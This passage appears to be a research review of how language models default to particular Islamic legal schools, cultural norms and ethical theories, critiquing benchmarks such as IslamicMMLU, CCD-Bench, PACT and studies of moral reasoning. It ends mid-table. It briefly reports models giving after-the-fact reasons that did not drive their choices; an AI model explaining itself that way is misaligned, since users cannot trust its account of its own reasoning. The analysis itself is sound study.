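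The answer key could also explain it. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes, so the Hanafi reference answers may contain fewer errors. GPT-4o had a further advantage because it did the marking and had drafted the questions and reference answers, which people then reviewed. Its marks agreed with human ones fairly well in English (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well in Arabic (0.68).

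The prompts that Atif and colleagues include in their paper also name the school. Like the tests on Islamic inheritance, their test therefore measures models' knowledge rather than which school they follow by default.

### When the prompt names the school

Even when a question names a school, models sometimes give another school's ruling, as Abdelaal and colleagues found when they examined mistakes on their ordinary law questions. GPT-4.1 similarly ignored Wyoming's rule in the crash case. Models could make such mistakes because they default to one school or because they confuse the schools' rulings. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether the wrong answers usually come from the same school.

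The questions in *Sacred or Synthetic?* would suit such a check. One asks about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Hanafi and Maliki schools reject it and the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools accept it, so an answer that is wrong for the Maliki school may be right for the Shafi'i. Atif and colleagues count correct and incorrect answers but don't report how often an incorrect one matches another school.

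One test used a tenth of the questions to measure whether models abstain when told to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o never abstained in English, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. A sterner warning made GPT-4o more cautious in both languages, while Fanar abstained on 84% of the Arabic questions and 4% of the English ones. These percentages come from only 48 questions per language.

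Saying "I don't know" when unsure of a school's ruling is a different skill from disclosing that other schools rule differently. A model that can state all four schools' rulings correctly has no reason to abstain, but it could still present one ruling as if it were the only one. The test also discourages disclosure, because its prompts tell models to leave out unnecessary information and an answer with relevant extra detail can drop from fully to partly correct.

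*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the four Sunni schools. It tested nine models on 718 items from 38 legal texts in seven schools, including two Shia ones. GPT-5 scored highest overall, at 68%. Models did worst on tasks that needed exact knowledge, such as listing the conditions for a valid contract, and did better at explaining the reason behind a rule. As in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, the prompts generally name the school, often along with the book and its author.

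One of the 13 tasks is meant to test reasoning across schools, but its five items are too few to show whether a model can compare them. The printed example contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, his student and a member of the same school. GPT-5 got one of the five items right without worked examples in the prompt and three with them. Because the overall score weights every task equally, those two extra answers raised it by three points, more than GPT-5's overall gain from the worked examples.

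Elmahjub and colleagues also wrote 51 questions with false premises, some of which assigned a famous book to the wrong school. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each challenged 47 of them, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B challenged only seven. Some models can therefore correct a question about Islamic law when they can write out an answer. They might also have challenged the premise in *IslamicMMLU* that only one school's ruling is correct, but there they could reply only with a single letter.

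### A country as a clue to a branch of Islam

The choice between Sunni and Shia Islam is a less clean test, because the two branches disagree about religious authority as well as about particular acts. *SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) made 15 models choose between a Sunni and a Shia answer to 88 questions, in English and Hindi. Its main finding was that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 favoured Shia answers in English and Sunni answers in Hindi.

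Their own significance test doesn't support this claim. GPT-4o's answers changed from Shia in English to Sunni in Hindi on 17 questions, but changed the other way on 22. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern, and neither model's change was statistically significant. Most of the English results are also too close to an even split to show a preference. On 88 questions, a model choosing at random would usually pick each school 40% to 60% of the time, and every model in the English test fell within that range.

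Naming a country had a much larger effect. When the user wrote "I am from Iran" in English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the Sunni answer 9% of the time, compared with 64% for "I am from Saudi Arabia". Nationality is a reasonable clue to religion, since most Iranians are Shia and most Saudis are Sunni, but the model's reliance on it fails for a Sunni Kurd from Iran or a Shia from eastern Saudi Arabia. In Hindi, the country made little difference to the answers of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, which chose the Sunni answer 78% of the time for Iran and 80% for Saudi Arabia.

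Asking the models to reason before answering also changed their answers. With such a prompt, all 15 models chose mostly Sunni answers in English, and GPT-4o's Sunni share rose from 48% to 65%. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a model's default can depend on how it is prompted.

### A default outside every school

Someone who asks for personal advice may get an answer that follows no religious school. For *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) wrote 555 dilemmas for eight traditions, including Sunni Islam, Judaism, Roman Catholicism and Buddhism. They gave the dilemmas to five models in three ways: with no mention of the user's faith, with one line saying that the user practises it, and with a page of guidance from the tradition. After the user had pushed back once, two model judges scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise member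 would endorse).

For Sunni Islam and Roman Catholicism together, the average score was −0.03 when the prompt did not state the faith, 0.40 with the one-line statement and 0.71 with the guidance. Kadous and colleagues call the usual unprompted stance a "secular therapeutic default". They read a sample of the low-scoring answers and found models presenting binding rules as options and treating guilt as something to relieve, but they did not systematically count how often this happened.

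In one case, a new employee's weekly client meeting clashes with Friday congregational prayer, and he asks how to make praying alone at his desk work. He never states his religion, but his question makes it obvious. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly explained that the Friday prayer is a distinct congregational obligation, but then told him that only he could decide whether skipping it was acceptable. That advice assumes a framework in which personal choice comes first.

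The scoring standard is debatable because the judges always measured advice against the user's tradition, even when the prompt had not stated it. A model could therefore lose marks for giving a balanced answer when it had not been told the user's tradition. No person scored the full set of answers, and one of the two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the five models tested.

The Jewish dilemmas draw on *Mesillat Yesharim*, an 18th-century book about moral character, rather than on a code of Jewish law, so they don't test a choice between legal authorities. The eight traditions don't include Hindu law or customary law.

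The Protestant dilemmas come closest to the problem of the four schools. Kadous and colleagues first wrote one set for six denominational families, with a single page of guidance. Models scored 0.79 on the Lutheran dilemmas and 0.32 on the Methodist ones, and the researchers concluded that the scores reflected which denomination the guidance resembled. They then had a model use the texts of seven Protestant traditions to answer 50 everyday pastoral questions. The advice was the same on 39 questions, differed in emphasis on three and conflicted on eight, mostly about the use of force, oaths, money, and rules for the body, the calendar and the household. They kept 36 of the 39 and dropped the conflicts. Dropping them makes sense for measuring whether advice is faithful to Protestantism in general, but a default to one denomination would show up in those eight questions.

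## Whose cultural norms do models prefer when several are reasonable?

Researchers can check which school of Islamic law an answer follows because each school's rulings are in books, but cultures have no such code. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gives the example of how a family should share out its responsibilities. Some people would divide them by ability, some would defer to the eldest, and some would insist that men and women do equal work. A model that gives a single piece of advice has to favour one of these views, even if it can describe all three.

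### What the established benchmarks measure

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international opinion surveys, and compared a model's answers with those of people in each country. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) uses one of the same surveys to test how well models predict a participant's answer from facts about that person.

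Other tests measure cultural knowledge. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions about customs in 45 countries and regions. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday matters, such as what preschool children eat as a snack, in 16 countries and regions. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests adaptation to a stated culture. Models read short stories about etiquette and judge whether a character behaved acceptably. The prompt gives either the country alone, the country and a general value, or the exact rule.

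In all of these except GlobalOpinionQA, the prompt specifies whose norms apply. Like the tests of Islamic inheritance, they therefore cannot show which norms a model assumes by default. Every question in *BLEnD* names the place, so a model that assumed American manners whenever no country was mentioned could still get full marks.

### What happens without a country

Durmus and colleagues tested a default by first asking each question as the surveys had worded it, with no country added. Their model, an early one from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model moved towards Russian opinion but overshot. It put a 74% probability on calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, while only about 31% of Russians had said so.

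Results for newer models are more mixed. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey of values and compared the results with published scores for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Five models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran. Because the comparison covered only six countries, a model whose answers resembled Danish ones could have been classed as closest to the United States.

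The Iranian result is a reason to doubt the survey method, since it would be odd if Meta's model really had an Iranian outlook. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether such results reflect the model or the design of the test, and found significant limitations in the method. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) notes that survey questions often draw neutral or cautious replies, which hide any preference the model has.

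Values questionnaires are weak predictors of which values matter in a particular situation, even for people. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, gave a standard values questionnaire to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, then asked them to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. For any two values, a person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which one they would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

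Concrete situations give better evidence of an English-speaking default. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 of them from documented customs in 75 countries. In one, a host must decide what to do with a wrapped birthday present. The Indonesian custom is to put it aside and open it later. When the prompt named no country, the advice of three open-weight models matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

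Arif and colleagues also examined the numbers inside the models that represent the prompt just before the answer begins. Adding "United States" to the prompt changed those numbers less than adding any other country did. So before a country was named, the models were already in roughly the state that naming the United States would produce.

A stated country also outweighs the language of the prompt. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), all three models gave markedly more collectivist answers once the user had named a country. When the user also wrote in their own language, Claude's answers became even more collectivist and Gemini's became less so. This is compatible with Wang and Suresh's finding that language had a large effect on answers about laws and public services, because their prompts named no country, so the language was the main clue.

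### Ten answers to one dilemma

*CCD-Bench* gives a model ten acceptable answers to each question and records which one the model prefers, whereas the birthday-present test has one right answer for each country. Each answer corresponds to one of ten groups of societies, or *clusters*, such as Nordic Europe, Southern Asia and Latin America. The clusters come from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies.

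Rahman and Salam kept only the open-ended questions from an earlier test, which left 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education, science, the arts, wellness and lifestyle. For each dilemma, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote ten one-sentence answers, each based on the profile of one cluster but without naming the culture. A program compared the answers' wording, and o3 rewrote any that were too similar. Five reviewers and a senior reviewer then checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its own cluster and that all ten differed in meaning.

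Seventeen widely used models each picked one answer and explained the choice. Because models tend to favour options near the top of a list, Rahman and Salam rotated the order so that each cluster's answer appeared about equally often in every position. Answers listed first did get slightly more than their share of picks, but the rotation spread that advantage across all ten clusters.

A model choosing at random would pick each cluster 10% of the time. The table gives the average over the 17 models.

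| Cluster | Share of choices (%) | Difference from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2 | +10.2 |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4 | +2.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5 | +1.5 |
| Anglo | 11.3 | +1.3 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8 | −4.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6 | −4.4 |
| Average of the other four | 8.3 | −1.7 |

All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was also the most common choice in every subject area, ranging from 15.6% in lifestyle questions to 23.9% in family questions. Models from the same developer tended to make similar choices, but models from the same country were not particularly similar.

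Nordic answers alone account for two-thirds of the choices above chance, so Rahman and Salam's description of the result as Western-centric is too broad. The Anglo cluster is barely above 10% and slightly below Sub-Saharan Africa, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for the West.

The preference for Nordic answers in *CCD-Bench* differs from the American default in questions about public rules. A model asked about the minimum wage has to supply a country's rules from memory, and it may supply those that appear most often in its training data. In *CCD-Bench* the model is given all ten answers, so how often each culture appears in the training data may matter less than what sort of advice the model tends to endorse. Luther and Brown's survey had no Nordic country to compare with, so it could not have detected this preference.

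### Citing several values is not weighing them

The models' explanations look more pluralistic than their choices. GLOBE describes cultures along nine dimensions, and 87.9% of the explanations cited at least two. If the models had considered the competing values before choosing, the Nordic preference might result from some deliberation.

The count can't show that, because it includes any explanation that mentions more than one dimension, however it uses them. The most common pair was future orientation and performance orientation, found together in 6,732 explanations, about a fifth of those that cited more than one dimension. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) defines the first in terms of long-term planning and delayed gratification, and the second in terms of rewarding improvement and excellence. These two values seldom conflict. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad while their parents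 are ill, both values are reasons to go. An explanation that weighed the decision would also have to cover what the parents would lose and why that matters less.

The prompt also invited models to cite GLOBE's dimensions, so the high rate partly reflects how well they followed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 cited two or more dimensions in 98.6% of its explanations, the highest rate of any model, and had the strongest Nordic preference. Models that spread their choices more evenly tended to cite several dimensions slightly less often (r = −0.22). With 17 models, that correlation is too weak to establish a trade-off, but it doesn't support the idea that models that cite more dimensions spread their choices more evenly.

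Rahman and Salam also report that models rarely cite gender equality, which appears in 5.7% of their explanations. The abstract gives a figure of under 3% because it measures gender equality's share of all mentions that occur in pairs of dimensions, which is 2.7%.

The rate is low by either measure. Rahman and Salam compare it with a chance level of 11%, or one in nine, but most explanations cite at least two of the nine dimensions, so random citation would produce a rate of around 20% for each. A low rate does not necessarily show avoidance, because many dilemmas about science or the arts may not raise gender at all. A fair baseline would include only those that do.

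### One model wrote every option

The Nordic preference could come from the writing rather than the values. Because o3 wrote all ten answers, any habit in how it writes for a given cluster affects the whole test. It may have written its Nordic answers in the balanced, consultative tone of a typical chatbot and made its Eastern European answers blunter. Models that prefer their own usual tone would then choose the Nordic answer even if they didn't favour Nordic values.

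The safeguards don't rule this out. Rotating the order removes the effect of position but doesn't change the sentences. The reviewers checked whether each answer was reasonable in its cluster, not whether all ten were equally clear and helpful. Six people are also very few to judge customs in 62 societies. All 17 models put the Nordic answers first, but they were all given the same sentences, so their agreement doesn't rule out this explanation either.

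People don't always prefer the answer that expresses their preferred values, because they also judge its quality. Yao and colleagues examined a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics in which users had picked the better of two replies and explained why. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. Users didn't steadily mention values more often as the values in the two replies diverged further. Models may choose differently from people.

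Similar answers may also split the vote, as they could in the test of the four Islamic schools. For example, the Southern Asian and Middle Eastern answers might both recommend deferring to one's elders. The reviewers confirmed that the ten answers differed in meaning, but some could still be much closer to each other than to the rest.

It also isn't clear which feature of the Nordic answers explains the models' preference for them. Rahman and Salam describe them as highly egalitarian in one place and as meritocratic but still hierarchical in another.

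The differences between models are better supported. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Nordic answer almost twice as often as Command R did. Phrasing alone can't explain that gap because both models received the same text, so they must differ in their values or in how strongly phrasing affects them.

The test also covers only some of the languages and models people use. Rahman and Salam wrote every dilemma in English and left out specialised reasoning models, and developers have since replaced most of the models they tested. Choosing an answer is also easier than writing one. When Arif and colleagues named the country, the models they tested picked the documented custom from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but recommended it in freely written advice only 58% to 75% of the time. A model that picks Nordic advice from a list therefore may not give Nordic advice when it writes its own answer.

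### When a person's preference conflicts with the local norm

Even after a model has identified the relevant culture, it has to weigh that culture's norm against what a person wants. *Whose Norms?* tests this with a benchmark called PACT. In one example, a guest in Japan would rather keep their shoes on in a home where the host expects people to remove them. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

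PACT always names the country, so it can show whether a model's answers favor the culture or the individual when the prompt supports both, but not which country's norms the model assumes by default.

The researchers took norms from *NormAd* and from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal preference that conflicted with each one. They then varied the ages and genders of the two people, the visitor's country, and which of the two wanted to depart from the norm, producing 318,720 versions. The table shows the percentage of the time each model allowed the preference.

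| Model | CultureAtlas scenarios | *NormAd* scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 28 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13 | 8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 |

Every model followed the norm more than half the time, and Mistral almost always did. The top and bottom of the ranking are the same for both sources of scenarios, but DeepSeek and OLMo switch places. Llama's rate of allowing the preference also varied from 74% to 78%, depending on how much the prompt revealed about age and gender. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

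These are all small models. In tests of larger ones, Llama was again the most permissive and Mistral the least. The larger models allowed the preference in 1.9% of cases when the visitor wanted to depart from the norm and the host wanted to keep it. When both people wanted to depart from it, the rate rose to 26.2%. In the other cases, roughly three in four, the models upheld a custom that neither person wanted. The forced choice may exaggerate this, since a model writing freely could suggest that the two people talk about it.

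### Why country seems to matter more than age or gender

According to *Whose Norms?*, country shifted the models' choices by an average of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. Models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings and followed the norm more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. Llama was most permissive in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and strictest in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

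This pattern could come from a stereotype about traditional societies or from differences between the scenarios. The researchers varied age or gender by changing a detail within the same story, but each norm comes from the country where its story is set, so changing the country usually means changing the story. One Afghan scenario is about whether a visitor covers her hair before going out with the family, and one American scenario is about how much to tip. A model might be stricter about the first because it gives more weight to religious dress than to tipping in any country. The researchers acknowledge that the country effect partly reflects the kinds of norms in each country's scenarios.

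The visitor's country gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers could change it without changing the custom at stake. Models allowed the preference in 12.2% to 16.7% of cases, depending on whether the visitor came from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one, and were strictest with locals. That 4.5-point range is still larger than the effects of the visitor's age (1.4 points) and gender (0.8 points). Being stricter with locals is also fairly sensible, since many hosts forgive a foreigner for something they would mind from a local.

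### People disagree most about their own culture

There is no established correct answer to whether the guest in Japan should take off their shoes, so the researchers surveyed 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed participants scenarios from a set of 63, some set in the participant's own country and some abroad. Participants said what they would personally do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table shows the percentage of the time they chose the personal preference over the norm.

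| Participants from | What I would do | What is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42 | 30 |
| South Africa | 34 | 41 |
| India | 24 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 24 | 22 |
| United States | 23 | 27 |

Americans in this study were the least likely to say they would follow their own preference, although cross-cultural psychology commonly describes them as individualists who put personal choice first. They also thought society was more permissive than they were themselves. People may follow a custom out of politeness even when they don't believe anyone requires it.

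The most important finding is that participants agreed least when they judged scenarios set in their own country. The researchers measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular option. The format may be part of the reason, because the instructions told participants which option followed the local expectation. Someone who knows nothing about Finnish saunas has little else to go on, but a Finn would know that the answer depends on who else is there, how old they are and whether they are family.

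Other studies find similar variety within countries. For *BLEnD*, Myung and colleagues asked five people from each place about everyday habits, and on average only 3.16 of the five gave the most common answer. Yao and colleagues compared the value scores of groups, such as older and younger people or people from different regions, within each of their four Asian cultures. The average difference was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. Small groups exaggerate such differences, but these groups also differed from their culture as a whole more than random samples of its members did.

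This undermines the idea, built into many benchmarks, that a cultural question has a single correct answer. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, reviewed 20 benchmarks and found that they often treat countries as cultures and individual annotators as representatives of a whole culture. Some benchmark designers also discard disagreement. Chiu and colleagues checked more than 3,000 questions and kept only the 1,696 on which at least four of five local annotators agreed on an answer. That makes sense for a test of knowledge, but it removes the questions on which a culture is divided.

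Even among the questions that remained, models did worse when more than one answer was right. For example, chopsticks and spoons are both correct answers to a question about what Chinese people usually eat with. In the harder version of *CulturalBench*, a model had to mark each of four possible answers true or false. On average, models got all four right on 49.6% of questions with one correct answer, but on 20.9% of those with several. The gap for people was just 6.1 points.

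Models are also poor at recognising which norms people dispute. *Whose Norms?* had each model answer as various people from the five countries, then checked whether its answers varied most on the scenarios that had divided the human participants. The highest correlation, 0.24 for GPT-5.4 mini, would explain only about 6% of the variation. That model was also the best at choosing the majority's option, which a model can do without distinguishing a custom that 55% of people follow from one that 95% follow.

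The low correlation may partly reflect the method. If the persona in the prompt has little effect on a model's answers, the model will give the same answer every time, however well it can predict human disagreement. Asking it to estimate how a hundred Brazilians would split on a question would test that ability better. But if the model's advice doesn't vary, users will see the majority's norm even if the model can predict the disagreement accurately.

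When Yao and colleagues asked models to answer as members of a culture, the models' answers varied less between groups than real participants' answers did. They were also closer to what people thought their community expected than to what those people valued themselves. If researchers used such simulations to write the answer key for a cultural test, the key would therefore reflect what people think their community expects and miss much of their private disagreement.

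Disagreement within a culture also affects what should count as a mistake. Arif and colleagues added false claims to their prompts, such as that Indonesians open presents as soon as they receive them. The models mostly followed these claims, and only 16% to 43% of their advice still matched the documented custom. Arif and colleagues count this as a failure, which is right if the claim comes from an unreliable web page. But a woman in Jakarta who writes that people around her open presents immediately may be correctly describing her own family, and advice based on the national custom would then be wrong for her.

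## Which ethical theory do models reason from?

An elderly woman with late-stage dementia has only days to live. Every morning she wakes up terrified and asks where her husband is, because she has forgotten that he died five years ago. Her family can say that he is at the grocery store, which comforts her, or tell her the truth, which makes her grieve again. Two family members could disagree about what to tell her because they hold different ethical theories. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, gave this dilemma to three models.

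### Four theories and one lie

*Consequentialism* holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Its best-known form, *utilitarianism*, counts everyone's well-being equally and favours the lie because it spares the mother pain. *Deontology* holds that some duties and prohibitions apply whatever the outcome, and a strict deontologist would forbid the lie. *Virtue ethics* holds that the right act is what a person of good character would do, and here honesty and kindness conflict. *Contractualism* holds that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The mother could object to a principle that lets families deceive her, but she seems to have a stronger objection to one that makes her relive her husband's death every morning.

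A utilitarian and a contractualist may therefore both accept the lie, for different reasons. So researchers who want to know which theory a model uses often study its reasons as well as its verdict.

As with the doctor who might lie to a dying patient, no missing fact would settle which theory applies, though facts can change what a theory recommends. For example, if the mother forgets the news within minutes, a utilitarian has to count her grief again every morning. If the family say they are utilitarians, that shows which theory they want the model to use, but not whether the theory is true. A default to utilitarianism can at best be a guess about what someone believes, whereas a default to English law can be a good guess about where they live.

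### Reasons before and after a decision

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group had one to five people, who varied in age, gender, fitness and social status (a doctor or a criminal, for instance). Models answered under two sets of instructions, one to reason step by step before deciding and the other to decide first and then explain.

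The researchers read roughly 100 responses and listed 16 reasons, eight for each theory. The consequentialist reasons include saving the most lives and saving the people with the most years left to live. The deontological ones include treating everyone equally, obeying the law and protecting the vulnerable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked which reasons each response used. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

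The main score is the share of reasons that are consequentialist minus the share that are deontological, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). The last row of the table shows a separate score for the decisions, from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger group).

| | Reasons before deciding | Reasons after deciding |
|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | +0.05 | +0.23 |
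| Age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| Saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that models favour duties when reasoning before a decision and consequences when explaining it afterwards. The averages show only that models appeal to duties more before deciding than after. Before deciding, models gave about 53% consequentialist reasons and 47% deontological ones. Afterwards, the consequentialist share rose to about 62%. Deontological reasons outnumbered consequentialist ones before the decision only in the dilemmas about gender and, narrowly, social status.

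Reasoning models relied even less on duties. In six pairs of similar models, the ordinary versions scored −0.08 on average and the reasoning versions scored +0.09.

The order of the instructions also changed the decisions. Models that decided first saved the larger group less often, so the choices they explained were partly different. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model answering immediately relies on associations with kinds of people, then justifies the result on consequentialist grounds. For example, a model that saved one doctor instead of five criminals could then cite the doctor's future contribution to society.

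Oddly, models that reasoned first mentioned duties more but also saved the larger group more often. The way the researchers labeled the reasons may explain this. They count treating everyone equally as deontological, but they found that models using this reason more often also saved more people. If every life counts equally, five lives outweigh one, and utilitarians start from the same premise. The researchers also count rewarding past contributions as consequentialist, although no decision can change the past and the idea sounds more like giving people what they deserve. Moving either reason to the other theory would change the scores.

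A stated reason is therefore weak evidence of a default theory, especially when it follows the answer, because text written after a decision can't have influenced it. Reasons written before the answer can influence it, and in this study they predicted the choices better, though the correlation doesn't prove that they caused them. If a chatbot tells the family to lie and then adds that this will minimise suffering, we can't infer that it compared how much suffering each option would cause before it answered.

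### The same theory in most languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared moral reasoning in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. To study the ethical theories behind this reasoning, they took explanations from one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which had reasoned in each language about whether actions were permissible. Llama 3.3 70B then scored each explanation for ten ethical frameworks. These included the familiar theories as well as care ethics, which stresses relationships and the needs of dependants, and divine command theory, which grounds right and wrong in God's will.

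Utilitarianism had the largest share in five languages, from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology had the largest share, at 0.38. Divine command theory never exceeded 0.03, even in Arabic. Wang and Suresh found that the country whose institutions a model assumes depends heavily on the language of the prompt. The ethical theory it uses seems to depend less on language.

Farid and colleagues connect the Hindi result to research that finds more emphasis on duty and community in South Asia. But the result may instead reflect the models' weaker command of Hindi. The 13 models they tested matched native speakers' judgments worst in Hindi, scoring 0.32 against 0.75 in English, and their Hindi explanations were shorter. A model with less command of a language might state a rule and stop, whereas in English it would go on to discuss effects.

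The labelling was also less reliable in Hindi, where reliability mattered most. An expert checked 40 explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, and the average error in the framework scores was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. Part of the material comes from ETHICS, a widely used benchmark with separate sections on utilitarianism, deontology, justice and virtue, so the mix of questions partly determines the mix of theories in the answers.

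### Rule-breaking where institutions are weak

Paying an official informally for a permit is plainly bribery in a country where permits arrive on time, but some people would see it as a reasonable way to cope where nobody gets a permit without paying. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models judge such acts more leniently in languages whose speakers live with corruption and unreliable courts. Six models rated dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, in two studies with predictions registered in advance.

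The first study used prompts that openly named the institutional problem. Across 48,128 ratings, languages did not differ more on questions about institutions than on private matters such as deceiving a friend, and the differences between languages did not track differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom.

The second study added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear. Languages differed more on these than on the private dilemmas (p = 0.007). The main prediction was that they would also differ more on these than on the versions that named the problem, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.086). The correlation with real institutions was weak (r = 0.16). It rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee left out Chinese, a step he took after seeing the data and describes as exploratory.

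Another reason to be cautious about the significant result is that the unclear dilemmas had one translation per language, while the others had two. Averaging over two translations smooths out quirks of wording, which could make languages look more alike on the other dilemmas.

Even a clear result would not have shown that models use different theories in different languages. A consequentialist can condemn the payment in Denmark and excuse it in Bangladesh without changing theory, because the consequences differ. In that case, the language would have changed the facts the model assumed. Powdthavee tried to classify the style of reasoning directly, but the three models acting as judges agreed too little to meet the standard he had set in advance.

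### Several theories in one chain of reasoning

Most of these figures are averages over many answers, which can hide changes within a single answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. Another model then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The top-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same through all four steps in only 16% to 18% of answers.

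This switching is less erratic than it sounds. If the leading theory were picked at random at each step, it would change 80% of the time, and fewer than 1% of chains would keep the same theory throughout. The lead was also usually narrow. The leading theory typically got about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could register as a change of theory.

All three models moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, where they were told to evaluate the situation "from multiple perspectives". The researchers acknowledge that this wording may encourage models to weigh harms against benefits.

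It is unclear whether the changes are a fault. The scoring model also rated whether each change was justified, and the scores averaged about 0.19. Chains with no change automatically scored 1 and account for nearly all of that average, so the scoring model must have rated almost no change as justified. But human annotators judged 94% of the changes they reviewed to be logical. Someone thinking about the mother with dementia might well consider honesty first and then her distress, and few people would call that confused.

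Models' verdicts were less stable when their reasoning mixed theories. Huang and colleagues used three types of argument against the conclusion of each of 40 reasoning chains. The models changed their position 88% of the time when the chain had switched theories and 68% when it had kept to one. The difference was largest when the argument appealed to consequences (80% compared with 40%).

Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether models stay consistent within one theory. For each of four dilemmas, they wrote three questions each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, without naming the theory. Each of three small open models answered all 36 questions. With help from AI agents, the researchers translated the 108 answers into formal logic and checked each set of three for contradictions.

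Their headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%. It comes from seven of nine pairs of answers about the mother with dementia, under deontology. Adding up the results for individual models gives 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or 18%: nine under deontology, seven under utilitarianism and three under virtue ethics. (The overall averages printed for utilitarianism and virtue ethics are higher than these results imply.)

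Some of the contradictions are also debatable. One deontological question describes lying as breaking a universal duty to tell the truth, and another describes telling the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Each asks whether the act is morally correct. The questions are not just rewordings of each other, because they concern opposite acts and different duties. Llama answered both by saying that it depended on the circumstances and that the lie could be compassionate. The researchers recorded a conflict because one reply made the answer depend on motives and consequences and the other on weighing honesty against harm, but most readers would probably see both replies as the same hedge.

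### Training a preference away

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to train a model to reason from a different ethical theory. They used two-option dilemmas in which utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics do not all support the same choice. In one, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answer key, in which killing him is right under utilitarianism and wrong under the other two theories.

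An and Du trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each theory. They rewarded it for choosing the theory's option and, to a lesser extent, for using the theory's vocabulary. They tested it on 50 new dilemmas with no theory in the prompt. The table shows the best scores at any point in training.

| | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
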